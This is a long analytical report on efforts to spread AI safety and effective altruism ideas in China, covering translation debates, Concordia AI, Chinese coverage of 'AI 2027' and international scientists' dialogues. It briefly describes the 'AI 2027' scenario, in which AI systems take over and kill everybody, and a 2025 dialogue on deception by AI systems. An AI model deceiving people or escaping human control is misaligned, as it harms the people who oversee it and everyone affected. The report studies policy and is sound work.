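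He also thought effective altruism was very hard to put into Chinese. The first translation, 有效利他主义, was literal. Its word for altruism implied a great deal of self-sacrifice, and the whole phrase sounded foreign and, worse, like a political ideology. Its last two characters, 主义, also end the Chinese words for socialism and Marxism. One candidate for "existential risk", 生存危机, differs by a single character from 生化危机, the Chinese title of the *Resident Evil* video games, which is awkward when trying to interest professors in the subject.

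The examples would have to change as well. Chinese writers use far more historical analogies and ancient quotations than English ones do, so Todd suggested quoting Mozi, who taught universal concern for all people around 400 BC, instead of the modern philosopher Peter Singer. Advice about giving to charities in Africa would not suit Chinese readers either, because few Chinese donors gave abroad and the government barred foreign nonprofits from raising money in the country. A commenter on *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages* passed on a similar warning from a Chinese screenwriter. She had seen many American writers with fluent Mandarin fail with Chinese audiences, because they wrote battles between good and evil for people who expected a story to move from balance to imbalance and back. Her claim about Chinese storytelling is sweeping, but it does show that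 accurate language may not be enough to reach an audience.

Todd was also unhappy with the English texts. The standard introduction, *Doing Good Better* by the philosopher William MacAskill, focused on donations and global health. By 2018 Todd and his colleagues thought that careers and policy often mattered more than donations, and that catastrophic risks and new technologies were more urgent. A Chinese edition would have given readers a partly outdated account of what the movement's leaders believed.

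Finally, he doubted that publicity worked. He thought a committed person might put in ten times the effort of a casual supporter, for instance by giving away 20% of their income instead of 2%, and might use that effort ten times as effectively, which would make them worth a hundred casual supporters. Both factors of ten are guesses, but the conclusion would hold with much smaller numbers.

Todd proposed starting with personal contact. Chinese-speaking effective altruists would talk to friends and friends of friends, and hold small events for people with useful expertise. A survey of the movement had found that people most often joined through personal referral, which suggested that a new group could do without press coverage. Once the group had about 100 people, they could start writing and test the results on people they already knew. They would publish only after a lot of testing, and even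 then Todd preferred books and podcasts to short articles. He wanted someone to work out what MacAskill would have written if he had been Chinese, rather than translate in the ordinary sense.

### Objections from people who had tried it

One reader was surprised to find the post among the most upvoted ever on the Effective Altruism Forum. Some replies came from people who had built groups outside the English-speaking world.

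David Moss, who had studied local groups, thought that most of Todd's points were objections to mass publicity and gave little reason to deny a small group a few good texts in its own language. Moss knew several organisers who wanted such texts, and he wasn't sure a group could grow to 100 members without them. He also argued that people who write their own version from scratch may drift much further from the original than a translation would. If *Doing Good Better* was misleading, he thought the movement should quickly write a better book in English. That book would also need correcting a few years later, so in his view Todd was weighing a series of small improvements against years of delay.

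Todd answered that hardly anyone translates a text and then keeps it within a small group. In his experience, people went straight to publishing the book or launching a website. This is a fair observation about enthusiasts, but it is at least as good a reason to ask them to be discreet as to ask them to wait.

The best evidence for lock-in came from Germany and Switzerland, where the movement had published books by MacAskill and Singer in German but left most of the advanced material in English. Someone who reported on the Effective Altruism Foundation's experience there said that journalists kept asking about donations and that many articles quoted Singer's views on infanticide. The foundation found both impressions very hard to change. But Todd had described the same misunderstanding about donations in Britain and America, where nobody had translated anything. Another commenter considered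 Germany the movement's most successful venture in a language other than English, so although lock-in evidently happens, it had not stopped the German movement from growing.

Jan Kulveit, who had helped to build the Czech movement, was more worried about how waiting would affect the people doing it. Those able to adapt the ideas well could also do machine-learning research, found a company or go into finance, so they might leave. It was also hard for them to spend time getting to know the movement's core. On an academic salary alone, a conference in Oxford would have cost Kulveit more than a month's disposable income, even with a large discount. He suspected that people at the centre also underrated foreigners who spoke imperfect English or came from unfamiliar universities. He thought the Czech group might have broken up if it had waited longer.

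He also disputed the assumption that every local change does damage. A new country might come up with a better version of effective altruism, he argued, and the improvement could spread back to Oxford and California. More countries would mean more experiments, and the movement could start with small ones, where mistakes would do limited harm.

Todd replied that the Czechs had already partly followed his advice, since they began with native speakers who knew the movement well and could read its English texts. He asked how accurately the Czech press had portrayed them and whether they had put off anyone important. Kulveit thought the coverage had done little damage. He also agreed that China was extremely difficult and said it should not be treated as a typical case, so his experience is better evidence against Todd's general rule than against applying it to China. Another commenter suggested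 a trial in Taiwan. This would have tested the wording, but not how the ideas fared under the mainland's censorship, which was one of the main things anyone needed to learn about.

A Chinese national living in the West broadly agreed with Todd but raised a difficulty with his alternative, saying that the Chinese government watches foreign social movements that recruit people. About ten years earlier, the commenter's missionary friends had described how the police monitored their religious activities, kept gatherings below 20 people and sometimes harassed them. The commenter did not know whether this was still true, or whether effective altruists would be treated the same way.

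This seems to me the most serious problem with Todd's plan for China. He treated personal contact as the cautious option because a conversation leaves no website behind. But to a Chinese official, a foreign-inspired network that privately recruits elite students may look much more suspicious than a book in a shop, which a Chinese publisher has gotten past the censors. The same commenter suggested having professionals translate a small set of core texts, then wondered whether the likely first members, elite students and urban professionals, needed translations.

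### What appeared in Chinese

Commercial publishers did not wait for the movement to decide whether to translate its ideas. By May 2016 China CITIC Press had published a Chinese edition of Murray Shanahan's *The Technological Singularity*, a book about a possible intelligence explosion. China Daily's *Chinese edition of Technological Singularity comes at right time* (2016) reported that China's technology industry was already hotly discussing such ideas. Zhao Tingyang also wrote his essay on superintelligence, which Ding translated into English, without depending on the movement's translations.

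*Human Compatible* (2019) was the book effective altruists most wanted Chinese researchers to read. It is by Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook. In October 2020 a LessWrong user asked why there seemed to be no Chinese edition, and wondered whether the most influential people in the field could all read the English one. Someone who had talked to a person following translation work in the movement's Hong Kong group replied with long quotations from Todd, and said his arguments applied "just as strongly" to effective altruists' version of AI safety.

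I don't think they do. Russell's argument is about how to design machines, and readers can accept it without giving away their income or joining anything. Russell had a reputation among Chinese computer scientists that no effective altruist organisation could match. The person who replied also noticed that Todd himself had recommended books for a specialist audience.

The Chinese edition, *AI新生*, was coming soon anyway. Huang Tiejun endorsed it in 2021, the year of his own article on AGI risk. On the Effective Altruism Forum, an account called gpcn, which represents people who work on China and global priorities, wrote that the group's growth had "helped to support" the translations of this book and *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk. The support could have been money, advice or introductions to publishers. Ord's book became *危崖*, roughly "perilous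 cliff", a main title that avoids the phrase resembling a video game.

By 2022 Chinese readers could also get Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of technical research. When someone pointed out that the links to the Chinese issues all led to the English site, Xiaohu Zhu replied that the two were in sync again. The German commenter had warned about this kind of upkeep in 2018, saying that although it is easy to translate a text quickly, the work of keeping the translation current never ends. Yudkowsky's novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which has brought many people to the rationalist community, has a Chinese translation too.

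Chinese institutions were meanwhile translating for their own purposes. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Translation Series on AI Ethics, Governance and Sustainable Development*, produced at the Chinese Academy of Sciences with foreign partners, aims to build trust between cultures. It quotes Confucius on being in harmony while remaining different, much as Todd had recommended for Chinese readers, but here a Chinese institution chose both the documents and the quotation.

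By then opinion within the movement had shifted. In January 2022 Todd wrote that he was "more pro-expansion" than before. He still thought his argument important for China, Russia and Arabic-speaking countries, but wished he had put more stress on the importance of expanding once there was a capable team of native speakers. He also praised the Tianxia Fellowship, a training programme in China. That August Open Philanthropy advertised for bilingual people to translate web pages about AI safety and effective altruism. In their notice, gpcn also looked forward to more translations, but still advised against broad publicity that would oversimplify the ideas.

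Some people thought Todd's caution had already done damage. In 2023 a newcomer to the forum, who had looked for a list of groups and found none, asked how to find effective altruists in China. One person jokingly recommended Todd, listed his qualifications, including his basic conversational Chinese, and said that his caution had delayed most translation into Chinese "for many years". He was therefore "without doubt the most influential China expert in our community". The joke works only if translation was delayed and Todd caused the delay, and its author gave no evidence for either.

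### How Chinese media handled "AI 2027"

"AI 2027", published in April 2025, tested the worry about censorship because it was more sensitive than anything Todd had in mind. The detailed scenario, by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo with Scott Alexander and three others, describes AI systems that begin to automate AI research and soon become superhuman. A fictional American company races a Chinese one called DeepCent, and Chinese spies steal an American model. The scenario has two endings, one in which AI kills everybody and another in which the Americans slow down in time to control their system and a revolution later takes place in China.

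*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* (2025), by two pseudonymous researchers, examined nine Chinese items, mostly from the first few days after AI 2027 was published. The report's English website was accessible in China without special software. Chinese writers had summarised the scenario within a day, without anyone in the movement having to decide whether China was ready for it.

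The most prominent article came from the technology outlet 新智元 (New Intelligence Era) and appeared on two mainstream platforms, Sina Finance and The Paper. Its version of the timeline left out every reference to China, including DeepCent, the espionage and the race. But it kept the loss of control, and in its last entry, for December 2027, humans have only a few months left to decide their own future. The article also reported Kokotajlo's earlier estimate of a 70% chance that AI destroys humanity, quoted critics of the scenario, and called some of its authors' views extreme.

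This is encouraging for people who want to talk in China about dangerous AI, but less so for those who want to talk about the race. A mainstream site could report a possible AI takeover as long as the account left out China. But the race drives the plot of "AI 2027", because each side keeps going out of fear that the other will win. Readers of the cut version therefore learned that AI might take over in 2027, but not why the people building it wouldn't stop.

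Who made the cuts is not publicly known. The author may have made them out of caution, an editor may have stepped in, or the platforms may have had instructions. The study leans towards self-censorship, and suggests that officials left the subject alone because few people were paying attention, since censors care most about material that could mobilise crowds. If so, the episode is weak evidence of what would happen to a campaign that reached a mass audience.

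Some omissions may have causes other than censorship. One user of the video site Bilibili posted the first 46 minutes of a three-hour interview with Alexander and Kokotajlo, ending before the sections on China and on misaligned AI. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* treats this as a sign of censorship. But the excerpt consists of the first four sections in their original order, so the uploader may just have lost interest.

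Other writers kept the politics but disguised it a little. One blogger, who may not live in China, covered the race and the espionage at length but referred to the country by a nickname, 东大 ("East Big"). The most faithful short summary presented the scenario as science fiction. It included the stolen model and even Taiwan, and had 24 views two weeks later.

The liveliest discussion took place on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, where a thread about the scenario drew more than 155,000 views. The only full Chinese translation the researchers found, made with Google's Gemini model, had 105 views. Many of the Zhihu users had evidently read the English. Some dismissed the scenario as half science fiction or as an attempt to influence American policy, and one took it more seriously because Kokotajlo's earlier forecasts had done well. Users repeatedly complained that the scenario made China the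 villain. One asked why former OpenAI staff hated China when, by that user's figure, 28% of the company's employees were Chinese immigrants. A better translation could not have fixed this, because these readers had understood the text and disliked what it said about them.

The coverage also produced a small case of lock-in. Several Chinese pieces gave the report's length as 76 pages instead of 71, apparently because they had copied one another. Todd was right that early mistakes spread, but less right to suppose that the movement could prevent this by holding back its own translations, since readers then get their first impression from somebody else's summary.

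### Did waiting cost anything?

Todd's caution probably did little harm where senior AI researchers were concerned. Huang and Gao's group, at least, had not needed translations, and *Human Compatible* reached Chinese within about two years of its first publication, which is not slow for a translated book. If his caution delayed anything for long, it was more likely introductions to effective altruism, or material for students and a general public who would not read a technical book in a foreign language.

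There is a little evidence that such readers would have been receptive. A Chinese AI-safety advocate wrote on LessWrong that an interview with the magazine *Sanlian Life Weekly* had received more than 100,000 views on WeChat and only positive comments, and that a few readers had got in touch to ask about AI safety or effective altruism. WeChat lets publishers choose which comments to display, so the positive comments are weaker evidence than they seem. But a national magazine had presented the subject to a large audience without any obvious harm.

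The Portuguese translations are a rough comparison. A Brazilian effective altruist said that most members in Brazil had discovered the movement through the English originals, often while studying abroad, and that the translations mainly helped them connect with one another afterwards. If China was similar, a lack of translations would have left Chinese groups without shared reading but with nearly as many recruits, which is close to what Moss had predicted.

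Whether the delay was reasonable also depends on how much time people thought they had. Suppose, for illustration, that a good launch in China would bring one unit of benefit a year for 20 years, that a botched launch would permanently halve this, and that waiting three years would guarantee a good launch. If *p* is the chance that an immediate launch goes wrong, launching immediately is worth 20 − 10*p* on average and waiting is worth 17, so waiting is better only if *p* is above 30%. If AGI will arrive in ten years and outreach is useless after that, the values are 10 − 5*p* and 7, and waiting is better only if *p* is above 60%. Anyone who expected AGI soon therefore had good reason to accept a clumsy translation. In 2018, one commenter had similarly said that getting people involved sooner might be worth slower growth later.

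Showing that Todd's post did real damage would require finding specific translations that a funder, publisher or volunteer abandoned because of it, and then showing that nobody else supplied an equivalent. Grant records and correspondence from 2018 to 2021 could settle the first part. The 2020 exchange on LessWrong shows only that people were quoting the post when the subject came up. A survey of Chinese students and researchers who now work on AI safety would also help, if it asked what they read first, when, and in which language. If most of them began with English papers or a foreign supervisor, earlier translations would have made little difference to them. But the survey would miss the people a delay would have harmed, those who never entered the field because they had nothing to read. Detecting them would require comparing similar universities or student groups that got Chinese texts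 at different times.

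## What was done to build a safety community inside China?

In February 2018, a month before Benjamin Todd published his warning against hasty translation, he and Brian Tse, who later founded Concordia AI, wrote a guide to the approach he preferred. *Improving Sino-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks and other key problems* (Todd and Tse, 2018) advised effective altruists to become specialists on China. Most of what followed was also small in scale: a few fellowships and student groups, modest grants, and one organisation in Beijing that became far more visible than the rest.

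### Specialists instead of a campaign

The guide's premise was that the movement lacked knowledge of China rather than money. Its organisations wanted to understand the country but struggled to find people who knew both China and effective altruism, or who had contacts among the relevant Chinese experts. The version now online, 80,000 Hours' *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*, calls for about ten people who have spent at least three years studying these subjects or living in China. Four might work on AI, two on biological risks and two on foreign relations. Producing ten such people would require 30 or more to try the career seriously, within a network of over 100.

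The suggested training was mostly ordinary preparation for a career involving China, such as learning Mandarin there, working for a Chinese technology company or a think tank, or winning a scholarship to Tsinghua or Peking University. More unusually, it also included time at effective altruist organisations in the West, so that those organisations would trust the specialists' judgement. A WeChat group for Chinese speakers already had around 100 members, and people met in Beijing, Shanghai, Hong Kong and Taipei.

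The specialists would form a few strong connections with Chinese experts. This avoided the lock-in that worried Todd and carried less political risk. 80,000 Hours pointed out that a one-party state is often wary of non-governmental groups seeking grassroots change, and that an organisation could hardly recover from being blacklisted.

This was mainly a plan for educating the movement about China. It would have given Western organisations better advice and contacts, but it left open who would teach Chinese students about alignment or persuade Chinese companies to test their models.

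### The case for and against the career

80,000 Hours later wrote a separate guide for people who wanted to work on AI. The current edition, *China-related AI safety and governance*, begins by arguing that AI safety is a public good. A country that makes AI safer bears the whole burden, including slower progress of its own, but shares the benefit with everyone else, so each country will do less than would be best for the world. Governments overcame this problem when they protected the ozone layer. AI may be harder because countries and companies also want to be first.

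The guide also argues that very few people do this work. Its guess is that fewer than 1,000 people worldwide work full-time on AI governance and that less than a tenth of them try to improve coordination between China and the West. The evidence for that fraction is thin. It comes from October 2021, when three of the 60 staff and affiliates at two prominent organisations worked on China. The guide still uses this estimate, though much of the rest has been updated for 2026.

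80,000 Hours lists four conditions for having a large impact. The person must be in a position to influence important decisions when they come up, and must have the judgement to improve them. AI must turn out to matter as much as people fear or hope. The coordination problem must be solvable but not about to solve itself. If each condition independently had a 50% chance of holding, all four would hold about 6% of the time. 80,000 Hours gives no such figure, but it expects the typical person on this path to have little impact. It recommends the path because the rare successes could be very valuable.

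It also warns that someone who acts alone on a bad judgement could set back everyone else in a small field, and that someone who joins an AI company to make it safer might just help it move faster. The guide names DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot among possible employers, but advises working under leaders who already care about the risks, since attitudes are hard to change from inside. This advice is sensible for the individual, but it steers people away from the companies that most need persuading.

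Politics creates further obstacles. Time in China, or close contact with Chinese people, can make it harder for an American to get a security clearance. A Chinese citizen who studies abroad for more than six months may become ineligible for some public-sector jobs at home, such as certain police posts. The experience that makes someone a good go-between can therefore close off government careers in both countries. Britain has vetted Chinese postgraduates in AI since 2020, and in 2021 China sanctioned Europe's leading think tank on China.

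The previous edition, 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance paths*, which describes the situation in 2021, warned that people who wanted to stay in China might struggle to find a suitable supervisor. Its evidence of Chinese interest included a survey of 49 Chinese AI researchers, 71% of whom thought concern about AI safety in China was moderate and 6% significant. The current edition points to university groups in Beijing and Shanghai that already do safety research. It also relaxes the earlier advice about nationality, saying citizenship matters most in work close to the Chinese government, and mentions a visa that China introduced in October 2025 to attract foreign scientists and engineers.

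### The Tianxia Fellowship and other student programmes

Almost no public information is available about the Tianxia Fellowship, the training programme in China that Todd praised in January 2022. Its name, 天下, literally means "all under heaven" and is an old Chinese term for the whole world. There appears to be no public account of when the programme ran, how it chose its fellows, what it taught them, who paid for it or what the fellows did afterwards. Todd is a cautious observer and thought well of it, but outsiders cannot judge whether it worked without that information.

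An application form for the Tianxia Forum survives, though it doesn't show whether the same people ran both. Applicants had to have already spent about 20 hours on existential risks and on research into which global problems matter most. They also had to speak at least moderately good Mandarin or spend a fifth of their working time on China, and they could apply in Chinese or English. These rules kept out newcomers and suited a private forum for people who already knew the ideas.

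Some of the silence around such groups is deliberate. On the Manifund fundraising page *EA Community Building Initiative in China*, the organisers say they have chosen to remain anonymous and have removed much of the information about their project. They publish material on effective altruism adapted for Chinese readers, then form local groups from the people it attracts. They believe they arrived independently at Todd's idea of building a movement from scratch for local conditions. But they publish first, whereas he advised starting with personal contact and publishing only after long testing. The page shows $3,934 raised towards a goal of $70,000.

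A fellowship at New York University's Shanghai campus is better documented. According to *Retrospective case study of community building landscape*, the students read assigned texts each week, discussed them, and applied the ideas to their own lives and career plans. The organisers emphasised research and quantitative measures somewhat more than usual because they thought students there questioned more and wanted theoretical explanations. Those who finished became "NYU Shanghai Arete Fellows" and were invited to join other projects.

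That programme taught effective altruism in general, so it could produce AI safety researchers only if some fellows later chose that field. It also recruited at an international university, where students were unusually comfortable with English and foreign ideas. In 2023 the China and Global Priorities Group, the network behind the gpcn account, ran a six-week discussion group on AI and China, which was closer to AI safety.

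### How Brian Tse founded Concordia AI

Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, is the clearest case of someone who followed the 2018 guide's advice and then went beyond it. In *Chinese AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he traced his interest in AI to Tsinghua and a start-up making hardware for deep learning. The success of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, made him think about how anyone would govern such systems. He became a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that began at Oxford, and around 2019 he advised OpenAI on how to release early language models such as GPT-2. He then returned to Beijing and helped BAAI draw up one of the first sets of AI ethics principles from a Chinese institution. He founded Concordia at about that time.

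Tse was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before he turned to AI, according to SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), a conference biography that lists him as still affiliated with GovAI in April 2025. An older profile, GovAI's *Brian Tse*, calls his organisation Concordia Consulting. It credits him with the Chinese version of OpenAI's charter, the company's statement of its principles, and says he was advising several AI authors on publishing in China. Helping these texts reach Chinese readers was consistent with the guide against broad outreach that Tse had put his name to, since a charter or a serious book is material for specialists.

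Kwan Yee Ng, one of Tse's senior colleagues, had a similar background. She studied in London and then at Peking University on one of the scholarships that the 2018 guide recommended. According to Oxford Martin AIGI's *Kwan Yee Ng*, she was a research fellow at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and then worked with the international relations scholar Wang Jisi in Beijing before joining Concordia. Her career closely matches the guide's advice, though nothing in her biography shows that the guide influenced her.

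Concordia's Chinese name is 安远AI (*Anyuan AI*), and its first character is the 安 of *anquan* ("safety"). *The State of AI Safety in China* (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024) describes Concordia as a "certified social enterprise" and the only one in China that focuses on AI safety and governance. Chinese national law has no separate legal form for social enterprises, so the label alone does not show how an organisation is registered. The holder is often a company that an outside body has judged to put social aims first. *Brian Tse* (Bush China Foundation) calls Concordia a start-up, which also suggests a business.

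Zhou, Ng and Tse state in a disclosure that no government or political group funds Concordia, and that it has earned consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. They do not say there whether it receives grants from foundations. Its total income and staff numbers do not appear to be public. According to Partnership on AI, an international coalition it joined, Concordia has offices in Beijing and Singapore. It was hiring in autumn 2025.

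### Courses, standards and tests

Concordia's first public work in China was largely educational. Around 2022 it ran what one of its analysts described as the country's first lecture series on AI alignment. The speakers included Max Tegmark and alignment researchers well known abroad, such as Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah and Jacob Steinhardt. To attract an audience, the staff translated some works on alignment into Chinese. Concordia also organised what it calls the first AI safety and alignment fellowship in China, and it publishes on WeChat.

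The lectures gave Chinese researchers current problems to work on, which a book like *Superintelligence* does not. Concordia's analyst had complained that many Chinese safety researchers studied robustness (how reliably a system behaves) and interpretability (how people can understand its inner workings) but neglected questions such as how to specify the right goal. These researchers needed a reason to change topics, and contact with others who had done so, rather than a general warning about the danger.

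*My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, by a LessWrong writer, called Anyuan (Concordia) the only significant AI safety group in China, but complained that it worked only on field-building. The complaint has some force, because a field needs researchers as well as recruiters, but it is now out of date because Concordia has since moved into policy and into testing models itself.

Concordia advises government bodies and takes part in the national committees that write technical standards. It also served as deputy chief expert of the safety governance committee in the AI Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry association. Tse told The Cognitive Revolution that technology and policy circles are closely connected in China's AI cities, whereas Silicon Valley and Washington have different cultures. If he is right, a few well-placed experts can have a lot of influence, since standards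 also affect companies whose engineers have never attended a lecture on alignment.

In 2025 Concordia and Shanghai AI Laboratory published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, described in The Cognitive Revolution's notes as China's first comprehensive framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose AI. It sets "red lines" at levels of danger that developers should treat as intolerable, and "yellow lines" as early warnings. A company would test each model against these thresholds and, depending on the result, strengthen its safeguards or hold the model back. Concordia's staff then contributed to a technical report that applied the framework to more than 20 models in seven areas of risk.

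Concordia now runs such tests regularly and publishes the results on a monitoring platform. It launched the platform's second version in Shanghai in July 2026. According to Concordia's English newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, results for the first quarter of 2026 showed that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August, Concordia reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

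Concordia can test any model the public can use and embarrass a developer whose model does badly, which gives it some influence over companies that never asked for its advice. But the framework is voluntary, and its existence doesn't show that any developer has delayed or changed a model because of it. The best evidence would be a company adopting the thresholds in advance, then publishing a result that crossed one and explaining how it responded.

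Concordia's work has not made Beijing a gathering place for the field. *Dorms for AI Safety*, written by someone who lives between London and Beijing, says the lack of a central hub in China is an obvious disadvantage. It mentions Concordia and two newer organisations but says people don't seem to flock to them as they do to London or San Francisco.

### One message for China and another for foreigners?

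Concordia's English publications, unlike its courses, are meant to inform foreigners about AI safety in China. *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, which announced Concordia's first survey of the subject in October 2023, explained that foreigners knew little about Chinese thinking on AI safety and that the survey was meant to close this gap. Tse gave copies of the survey to people attending Britain's AI Safety Summit. Further editions followed in 2024, 2025 and July 2026. By May 2024 Concordia had briefed more than a dozen organisations, including Google DeepMind and the Brookings Institution in Washington, and its newsletter had over 700 subscribers. In autumn 2026 the newsletter covered new Chinese export controls, drafts of a national AI law and what might follow the summit between Xi and Trump.

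Concordia's main message to foreigners is that China takes AI safety more seriously than they think. Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a summary of a podcast with Ng and Tse, describes Chinese safety work as "much more advanced" than people generally appreciate and concludes that international coordination is quite possible. Tse later wrote an article for *Time* headlined "China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S." The message persuaded the host of The Cognitive Revolution, who had never been to China. After interviewing Tse, he argued that anyone who uses Chinese recklessness to excuse their own should have to prove it.

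Concordia works in China on the assumption that researchers and companies there are not yet doing enough. Running the first alignment course or writing the first framework for severe risks would have little point if the country already had plenty of both. Concordia therefore encourages Chinese researchers by showing them how much remains to be done, although it encourages foreigners by describing how much has already happened in China.

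These messages are compatible, since Chinese safety work can be better than Americans believe and still be inadequate. But a reader who heard only the first could become too optimistic. Concordia also has an incentive to encourage that optimism, because it depends on good relations with officials and has taken fees from Chinese companies. Zhou, Ng and Tse disclose the fees as a potential conflict of interest and say that none were related to their report.

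The English publications contain a good deal of unwelcome news. The 2023 announcement acknowledged that China was not using its strong regulatory tools against the risks of the most advanced AI. The 2024 report found that several influential industry associations had set up safety projects but worked mainly on content and data security. It also warned that no opinion poll on AI in China had a fully representative sample. The later test results are also unflattering. The headlines and podcast summaries are more optimistic than the reports, which is common among organisations seeking an audience.

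The double meaning of *anquan* also affects what each audience understands. In English, Zhou, Ng and Tse can say they are leaving out most security questions, such as protecting a model from theft. But on a Chinese industry committee for AI *anquan*, Concordia works with people who may have joined to discuss leaked data or forbidden content. It can therefore raise loss of control without introducing a new subject, though some of the people who agree with it may have a different problem in mind.

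### Who paid for the work?

The most easily traced foreign money mostly paid people outside China to study China. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, funds doctoral students who work on reducing the risks of AI competition between the United States and China. The five winners listed on its *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowship* page were at universities in Britain, the United States and Denmark.

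Other traceable grants were small. Longterm Wiki's *General Support of Oxford China Policy Lab* records a $10,000 grant from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, to the Oxford research group in July 2022, made through a Californian charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. In a comment on *War between the US and China*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, the group said the charity was supporting its plans for research on AI and US-China rivalry.

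Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, came closer to funding work inside the country. 80,000 Hours says it had funded several organisations doing work in China, but the movement's interests there also included farm animal welfare, so some of this money may not have gone to AI. The bilingual translators it advertised for in 2022 could have worked from anywhere.

Public records probably miss some of the money. A group that hides its members' names has little reason to name its donors, and a foreign funder might leave out a grant that could get its recipient into trouble. Chinese groups may therefore have received money that was never disclosed, but the known grants do not support the idea of a large foreign-funded campaign.

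### What the law on foreign nonprofits allows

The ban Todd mentioned restricts foreign nonprofits from raising money in China. It doesn't forbid them to spend money there, but other rules make that difficult. China's law on overseas non-governmental organisations, in force since January 2017, lets foreign foundations, associations and think tanks work in fields that include education, science and technology. A foreign nonprofit can open an office on the mainland if an approved Chinese body agrees to supervise it and the police authorities register it. Otherwise it can run a temporary activity for up to a year with a Chinese partner, such as a university or a registered social organisation, which files the details with the authorities. Private companies don't qualify as partners.

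Chinese law forbids organisations and individuals in China to accept money for the activities of a foreign nonprofit that has neither registered an office on the mainland nor filed for temporary activities there. It also bars foreign nonprofits from political activities and, unless the central government makes an exception, from recruiting members on the mainland. Separate regulations cover exchanges between Chinese and foreign universities, and between Chinese and foreign research institutes in science and engineering.

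These rules favour established institutions. A foreign university can work with a Chinese one on making models more reliable, and a foreign company can hire a Chinese consultancy, without going through this system. A foundation that wants to fund an informal student reading group in Wuhan has no equally simple way to do so, even if the reading is harmless. This may be one reason the traceable grants went to people abroad, although funders may also have worried about Chinese surveillance or American politics.

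The effective altruists' usual way of starting a field, giving small grants to individuals and student groups, was therefore poorly suited to China. It was easier to fund a professor through a Chinese university, but the professor had to want the money and the university had to agree. Chinese people without an institution had to find their own money. *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* described only one group in the country doing technical work on alignment, whose founder could not navigate Western nonprofit funding and so was paying for everything personally.

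## What have meetings between Chinese and foreign scientists achieved?

It was easier for senior scientists to meet than for foreign donors to support Chinese students, because established universities and institutes were willing to host the meetings. Most of these meetings are Track II dialogues, which are unofficial talks among experts who cannot commit their governments. (Track I talks are between governments.) The best-known model is the Pugwash conferences, where Western and Soviet scientists discussed nuclear weapons from 1957 on.

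The experts first agree on a text. They can discuss ideas that a diplomat could not raise without seeming to make an offer, and no government loses face if an idea is dropped. Each expert then takes the text home to officials who already know and trust them. Ideally, the officials adopt one of its proposals. Otherwise, they at least enter official talks knowing what experts on the other side would accept. AI scientists have agreed on several such texts and have presented at least two of them to senior Chinese officials. It is much harder to establish whether the officials did anything as a result.

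### The extinction statement and the summits

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Several Chinese scientists also signed it, including Zeng Yi and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research.

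The one-sentence statement didn't commit its signatories to doing anything, but it may still have been useful inside China. In its history of the China AI Safety and Development Association, the Carnegie Endowment credits the statement and Britain's 2023 summit with making AI safety a legitimate subject for government attention. A small group of Chinese scientists had been worried since the late 2010s, so on this account the foreign events mainly strengthened people who already held the view. Carnegie is not a detached observer, because its president, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, signed the statement of a later dialogue. But its explanation is plausible, because officials take less risk in raising a strange subject once famous Chinese computer scientists and two dozen foreign governments have raised it.

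At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, China joined 27 other countries in a declaration that acknowledged that the most advanced AI could cause serious harm and promised cooperation. The declaration put no limits on anyone's models. Beijing's interest did not obviously grow afterward. A Chinese official attended the next summit, in Seoul six months later, but China did not sign the ministers' statement.

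Zhipu AI went further than its government by signing the companies' safety commitments in Seoul. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, had signed a set of red lines at a scientists' meeting in Beijing two months earlier. The scientists' meetings may have influenced the company's decision, but the start-up could also have signed because it wanted to be listed alongside OpenAI and Google.

### The five International Dialogues

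The Beijing meeting was part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), the most important series of this kind. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, started it in 2023 with Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin. A small nonprofit, the Safe AI Forum, organises it. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists the signers of the first four statements, and Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) covers the fifth.

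| Place and date | Subject | Some signers from China | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, 31 October 2023 | Uncontrolled development of advanced AI | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi | Coordinated safety research and governance |
| Beijing, 10–11 March 2024 | AGI | Yao, Fu Ying, Xue Lan, Huang Tiejun, Zhang Peng | Red lines for AI development |
| Venice, 5–8 September 2024 | Safety as a global public good | Yao, Fu, Xue, Zeng, Tang Jie of Zhipu | Emergency agreements, proof of safety, research on verification |
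| Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025 | Deception by AI systems | Yao, Fu, Xue, Zhu Yibo of the start-up StepFun | Compulsory safety tests and red lines that others can verify |
| London, 17–19 April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin | Tests before release, and delays where needed |

Some of the foreign signers were prominent in the communities behind the outreach. Toby Ord signed in Beijing, and Max Tegmark in Oxford and Shanghai. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research organisation FAR.AI, signed the first four statements. But the series got its scientific standing from Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who took part from the second meeting on. None of the three needed effective altruism's help to be heard in Beijing.

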